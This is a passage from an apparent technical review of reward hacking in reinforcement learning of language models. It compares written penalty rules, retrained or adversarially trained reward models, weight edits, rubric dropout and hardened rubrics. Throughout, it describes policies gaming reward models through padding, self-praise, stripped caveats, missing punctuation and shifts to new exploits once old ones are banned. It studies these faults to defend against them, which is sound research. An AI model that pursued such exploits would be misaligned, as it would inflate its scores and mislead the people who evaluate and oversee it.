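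Both groups also trained a new policy on the final version of the reward from the first step. In *MetaRubric*, the new policy scored 9.04 on the medical benchmark, lower than with the original rubric. In *EvoRS*, it scored 60.6 on role-play, slightly below the untrained model. A criterion that suits a policy late in training may give a new policy little to learn from. These results don't show that developers should delay banning a known exploit, because the rewards consisted largely of requirements for good answers, and a ban has no effect on a policy that never breaks it. Training a policy with Dynalize's 20 penalties from the start would show whether prohibitions cause the same problem.

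Training with EvoRS took about 57% longer per step than training with the fixed general rubric. The agent's work took up about 6% of the total time, so most of the extra time went to scoring and other parts of training.

### New faults in the rules

Rules written by a language model can overlap even when another model checks for duplicates, so a reply can lose more than one penalty for a single fault. Five of Dynalize's 20 counselling penalties apply to explanations that the patient did not ask for. One covers scientific detail added to a simple activity, another covers the reasons for suggesting a tool, and the other three are close variants. If all five were active at 0.5 points each, one explanation of why a breathing exercise works could lower the reply's score by 2.5 points. That would reduce an otherwise equal reply's modelled chance of being preferred from 50% to about 8%. At least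 two of the five left the list within a few steps, so the full deduction may never have applied.

Some penalties also conflict. The one against filler applies to replies "mimicking casual conversation", while another, added ten steps later, applies to replies that sound "educational rather than conversational". A third penalises telling patients what they have realised before they agree, and a fourth penalises introducing an observation with "My hunch — and tell me if this misses the mark", which a counsellor might say to offer an interpretation without imposing it. Together, the last two could discourage the policy from offering any interpretations, even useful ones. Baldo and colleagues do not report having psychologists review the penalties, though the higher MindEval scores suggest that the penalties did no obvious clinical harm overall.

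Most of the 20 descriptions mention added length or padding, so the easiest way for the policy to avoid several penalties at once is to write less. That was probably an improvement here, because replies had become long when the policy was trained without penalties. But replies can also become too short, and in a later run with a retrained reward model, GLM 5.2 had to write a penalty against replies as short as "Night."

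Rules based on the policy's own responses can also drift toward allowing its faults. The first penalty for overlong stories applied to those well over 2,000 words, but the step 45 version set the limit at 2,500. Fan and Yoon warn about this drift, so they check each new wording against the original requirement.

New criteria can also reward the padding that rubric training already encourages. Rezaei and colleagues list the 13 criteria that o3-mini added for a prompt about making a chemical economically in the user's lab. At least seven reward extra material, such as purification steps, cost analysis and advice on larger-scale production, and these are worth 21 points in total. Only one rewards a concise answer, and it is worth 3 points, so a policy can earn far more by covering every extra topic than by leaving out the unnecessary ones.

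Testing a rule on good responses before adding it would catch some of these faults, but the comparisons behind Dynalize's reward model would be a poor test. A habit that the reward model overvalues may well be more common in the replies that the psychologists preferred. A psychologist could instead compare edited pairs of replies, like those that Mehta and colleagues use to check their criteria.

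## Comparisons with retraining the reward model and with other remedies

Developers usually fix a hacked reward model by retraining it on new human comparisons of the current policy's responses. Sun and colleagues cite Anthropic and Meta as examples. Anthropic reported in 2022 that its reward models and policies needed weekly updates, and Meta reported in 2023 that it had collected preferences every week over five rounds for Llama 2. Meta's chat model used about 1.4 million comparisons in all.

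Sun and colleagues claim that editing principles makes collecting new human comparisons unnecessary. They trained Dromedary-2 without any, and it scored 7.37 on MT-Bench, against 6.88 for Meta's chat model of the same size. But the two models share little beyond their base model, and SALMON's reward model had been trained on 160,000 existing human comparisons. Sun and colleagues did not run a proper test, which would start from a policy that had begun to hack its reward, patch the principles in one run, retrain the reward model on new comparisons in another, and compare the resulting policies.

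### Retraining on exploits that a policy has already used

From their counselling run with Dynalize, Baldo and colleagues had descriptions of 20 exploits and many responses that contained them, so they could target those exploits with new training data. For each prompt, they had at least eight responses. They chose a preferred response that triggered no penalty and scored in the top quarter under the original reward model, and paired it with one that triggered at least one penalty. They added the resulting pairs, about 15,000, to the original 30,000 and trained a new reward model.

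The new reward model was right on 78.61% of its test comparisons, and the original on 78.48%. A policy trained on the new model alone hacked it in the same way as before: its MindEval scores rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. Adding Dynalize's written penalties to the new model again gave better MindEval scores than using the model alone. Baldo and colleagues describe the 15 penalties from this run as mostly different from the original 20.

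This looks like displacement after retraining, as we would expect from the argument about the nearest unblocked strategy. The clearest sign is a change in length. Most of the original penalties mention padding, so the rejected responses in the new pairs were probably longer than the preferred ones. With the new reward model, the second penalty GLM 5.2 wrote was the one against replies as short as "Night." Only one penalty came before it, so the new reward model is more likely than the penalties to have caused the short replies.

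"Mostly different" is a slight overstatement, because at least five of the 15 penalties repeat faults from the original list. One concerns explanations that the patient did not ask for, two concern restating the patient's words, and two concern asking several questions at once. One of the last two has the same title as before, "Stacked multi-part questions". Retraining therefore seems to have left some of the faults it targeted in place and also allowed new exploits.

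It is also unclear how much the two lists would have differed by chance, since GLM 5.2 reads a small random sample of responses and words its penalties freely. In the run with longer conversations, which used the original reward model, its penalties also only partly matched the first list. A second ordinary run with the original reward model would have given a baseline.

More basically, nobody checked whether the new reward model had learned the corrections. Its test accuracy covers ordinary comparisons, and Baldo and colleagues report no separate accuracy on pairs that contain the exploits. Many of the 15,000 pairs may have taught the model very little, because a pair has less effect on training if the model already ranks it correctly. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a pair's effect on the scores is proportional to $\sigma(-\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the preferred response's current lead.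 This factor is 0.12 for a pair that the model ranks correctly by 2 points and 0.88 for one that it ranks wrongly by 2 points. If the penalised responses had the same spread of scores as all the others, a response from the top quarter would already outscore them in 87.5% of pairs. Exploits tend to score well, so the true share was probably lower.

The new pairs also contained no new human judgements. The written penalties determined which response lost, so any mistake in them carried over to the new model. In effect, the experiment compares two uses of the same written rules: subtracting the penalties from the reward during training, or using them to label pairs for a new reward model. The first use did better, and Baldo and colleagues add that it takes fewer resources because neither the reward model nor the policy has to be retrained from scratch. But the experiment covered one task, one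 way of building pairs and one round of retraining, whereas Anthropic and Meta went through many rounds, with people judging new responses each time.

### Training on the reward model's own mistakes

Retraining has done better when every new pair corrects a mistake. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a second policy, the adversary, to look for such mistakes. The adversary tries to write responses that the target reward model $R_1$ scores highly and another reward model $R_2$ scores poorly. Its own reward is

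$$
R_{\text{adv}}(x, y) =
\begin{cases}
R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x),\\
R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score of the starting policy's responses to the prompt. The constant $C$ is large enough that a response below the threshold always earns less than one above it. The researchers usually set $\lambda$ above 1, which pushes the adversary towards responses that $R_2$ scores very low.

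Bukharin and colleagues kept only the responses on which the two models disagreed unusually strongly. They paired each one with an above-average response from the starting policy and marked the starting policy's response as preferred. In every pair, the target model had ranked the rejected response higher. No person labelled the pairs, so the method assumes that the adversary's responses really are worse. The team added about 1,000 pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked that one too. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

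The attack had succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, the largest with 340 billion parameters. These models gave high scores to responses with no punctuation, or with random text in the middle. With the retrained reward models, reinforcement learning could run for three times as many steps before hacking appeared. Retraining only delayed hacking, but the result was still much better than the one Baldo and colleagues got from retraining, and it used far fewer pairs.

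However, the adversary can miss biases that both reward models share. Suppose self-praise adds 0.6 to the score under both models and $\lambda$ is 2. A boast changes the adversary's reward by $0.6 - 1.2 = -0.6$, so the adversary learns not to boast, and no pair against boasting enters the training data. In some of their experiments, $R_1$ and $R_2$ differed only in the random order of their training data, so both would have learned any bias in that data. Self-praise, padding and stock openings may be such biases. A person reading the responses can spot these and write a rule against them, but would be unlikely to think of a rule against missing punctuation, so the two remedies may suit different exploits.

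Retraining can also be too narrow, as a badly worded rule can. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) attacked reward models and search-ranking models by editing characters, swapping words or inserting irrelevant sentences. They found that training a model against one kind of attack often gave little protection against others. Combining several kinds of training could protect a model against an attack better than training aimed only at that attack. Reward models trained this way also reduced hacking in reinforcement learning.

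For several of these attacks, Tamber and colleagues made an altered copy $y'$ of each response and added a penalty to the training loss whenever the copy scored higher than the original:

$$w\,\max\big(0,\; r(x,y') - r(x,y)\big)^2.$$

They used meaningless edits and unrelated sentences, but a developer could append a boast instead. This would teach a preference reward model to give no credit for boasting, but not to penalize it. SALMON's patch went further and made the scorer mark responses down, which could also lower the scores of responses with honest caveats.

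Their tests were also much harsher than most tests of written rules. An attack could try 256 altered versions of a response at each of 512 steps, or about 131,000 in total, and models looked more robust than they were when the attack could try fewer. SALMON's test of its patch used a single passage of praise.

### Editing the weights instead of the text

Developers can also change a reward model without new training. Many reward models turn a prompt and response into a long list of numbers, $h$, and compute the score as a weighted sum, $r = w^\top h$. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, edited only the weights $w$. They took pairs of a good response and a hacked one, kept those where the reward model preferred the hacked one, and averaged the difference in $h$. This gave one direction for each type of hack. They then reduced the part of $w$ that lies along those directions:

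$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w,$$

where $P$ projects onto the space that the directions span. If moving along one of the directions used to add $s$ to the score, it now adds $(1-\alpha)s$. At $\alpha = 1$ the movement has no effect. The researchers chose values between 1.1 and 2.5 for their eight reward models, so features that used to raise the score now lower it. With $\alpha = 1.25$, for example, a feature that was worth 0.8 costs 0.2. This edit therefore carries the same risk as a written ban, that a good response with the feature loses points too.

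Their test set has 1,203 pairs covering 13 types of hack. Lawyers helped write the legal and compliance questions, and the hacked answers match the good ones in length. Removing appropriate caveats was one of the most damaging hacks, and one reward model preferred the good answer in only 21% of those pairs. For each reward model, the researchers targeted the three or four professional types of hack on which it did worst. They compared the edit with ordinary fine-tuning on hacked pairs mixed with general preference data. The figures below are averages over the eight models.

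| Reward model | Good response preferred, targeted hacks | Good response preferred, other hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.3% | 79.9% |
| Fine-tuned, five general pairs to each hacked pair | 69.6% | 82.1% |
| Weights edited | 86.2% | 80.9% |

In their summary, Liu and colleagues report that the edit gained 21.1 points over the original and 13.7 over fine-tuning on targeted hacks. These gains are slightly smaller than their results for the separate models imply, but the edit did much better on these hacks by either measure. Fine-tuning helped a little more on other hacks, which is weak evidence that learning from examples generalises beyond the named exploit.

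The fine-tuning data included only about 157 hacked pairs, compared with about 1,000 for Bukharin and colleagues. The researchers also didn't train a policy against the edited models, so the results provide no evidence about displacement. The method needs access to a reward model's internal numbers, so it can't be used on a judge that writes out a verdict.

### Remedies that name no exploit in advance

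A developer who doesn't know the exploit can still make the reward harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* describes the method that takes the least compute. At each training step, the code ignores a random fraction $f$ of a prompt's criteria but always keeps at least three. It scores all responses to the prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. The judge already grades the full rubric in one call, so dropout needs no extra calls.

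The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on medical and science rubrics for 600 steps. A stronger judge, which costs at least 20 times as much to run as the training judge, graded the policies on separate benchmarks.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
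| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout hardly changed the best score, but the policies lost less of it by the end of training. On the science benchmark, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Smaller models benefited less consistently, and on the medical task, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse result than dropping none.

The mathematics suggests why the decline only slows. Let $\delta_k$ be how far a response is above its group's average on criterion $k$. Before the rewards are standardised, dropout multiplies the response's average lead by $1-f$ and gives that lead a variance of

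$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2.$$

An exploit that scores above average therefore still does so in expectation, but its reward is noisier if it relies on one heavily weighted criterion. Suppose two responses each lead by 4 points, one through a single criterion worth 4 and the other through four criteria worth 1 each. With half the criteria dropped, both lead by 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 for the first and 1 for the second. The researchers regard this as intuition, not an established mechanism.

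They also tried dropping similarly worded criteria together, because a near-copy of a dropped criterion keeps rewarding the same behaviour. This worked better than ordinary dropout in both subjects and at every model size.

Dropout could interfere with a patch, because a patch is also a criterion. Suppose an exploit gains 1 point on one criterion, a patch worth 2 points forbids it, and the code drops each with probability one half. In a quarter of the steps, the code drops the patch and keeps the criterion that the exploit satisfies, so training favours the exploit. The clean response still scores higher on average, but a developer using both methods would probably do better to exempt patches from dropout.

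Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, looked for exploits before training any policy. For each prompt, one language model writes a rubric and then tries to write a bad answer that meets every criterion. For example, a rubric that checks only the capital of France would accept an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia. If a separate check confirms that the answer is seriously flawed, the model revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds the other requirements intact. This process repeats for up to seven rounds.

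The finished rubrics picked the better of two responses 77.09% of the time across nine test sets, compared with 70.11% for the first drafts. The best alternative, Zhang and colleagues' method of refining rubrics on strong responses, reached 73.97%. The number of criteria per rubric rose only from 4.36 to 4.66 on one group of tests, so most of the improvement seems to have come from rewording.

In one further test, the model only described possible faults, without writing an answer that showed them, and accuracy was 71.69%. On one set of difficult conversations, accuracy fell from 74.67% for the first drafts to 69.08%, perhaps because rules against imagined faults penalised good answers. In a second test, the model wrote answers to fit the rubric without trying to make them bad, and accuracy was 72.80%. A patch therefore seems more likely to help if the developer has a real response that defeats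 the current rules and checks that the new wording catches it.

Policies trained on the finished rubrics came first in 13 of 15 comparisons. The smallest policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 24.3%, compared with 22.8% with Zhang and colleagues' rubrics and 15.6% before training. Yang and colleagues did not measure hacking during these runs, but they take the length-adjusted gains as indirect evidence that it fell. The search also counts only answers that earn full marks, while a policy can gain from any exploit that raises its score above its group's average.

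A third option is to change what checks the criteria. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to answer questions about images and used ordinary code to check criteria wherever they could. A language model extracts a value from the response, such as a time or a number, and code compares it with the correct value. The extracting model isn't given the correct value, so it can't copy it. A judge checks the remaining criteria without access to the image, so it can't infer the answer from the image and credit the response with it.

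In a test on 1,000 deliberately bad responses, the scorer wrongly gave credit 18.0% of the time on the 250 written to fool it. That rate was 21.2% without the code checks, and 22.4% when the extracting model could see the correct values. For responses that never stated a final answer, removing the code checks raised the rate from 11.5% to 15.1%. These gains are modest, and responses written to fool the scorer still got false credit 21.4% of the time on the criteria that code checked, because the checks still depend on a language model's reading of the response.

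Across 15 benchmarks, the trained model averaged 77.7 to 78.2, depending on the training data, compared with 76.4 to 77.4 for models trained by checking only the final answer. Yu and colleagues did not train a policy on the same rubrics with a judge alone, so these scores don't isolate the benefit of checking criteria with code.

### Editing and retraining side by side

In the table below, "measured" marks an experimental result, and "argued" marks an inference from how the method works or from developers' statements about their practice. None of these experiments recorded the cost or time of both remedies on the same task.

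| | Editing written rules | Retraining the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The next batch of responses, once someone has written the rule (argued) | A new set of pairs, a new reward model and often a new policy; Anthropic and Meta worked in weekly rounds (argued) |
| Cost per scored response | A judge's reading of every response, or a slightly longer input for a scorer that already reads principles (argued) | Nothing extra once the new model is ready (argued) |
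| Need for human data | No new preferences in Dynalize, though its reward model came from human ones (measured) | Fresh human comparisons in the usual method; none for the added pairs in Bukharin and colleagues' work (measured) |
| Legibility | Anyone can read the rule and notice conflicts with others, but its weight may be unclear (argued) | People can read the added pairs, but not what the model learned from them (argued) |
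| Reach beyond the named exploit | Limited in Dynalize, where "Okay" kept spreading until a penalty named it (measured) | Mixed: about 2 points on other hacks in Liu and colleagues' test, but renewed hacking in Baldo and colleagues' run (measured) |
| Dependence on the judge | High: in Mahmoud and colleagues' audit, a weaker judge gave far more false credit (measured) | None while the policy trains, but a judge's errors can enter through machine-made labels (argued) |
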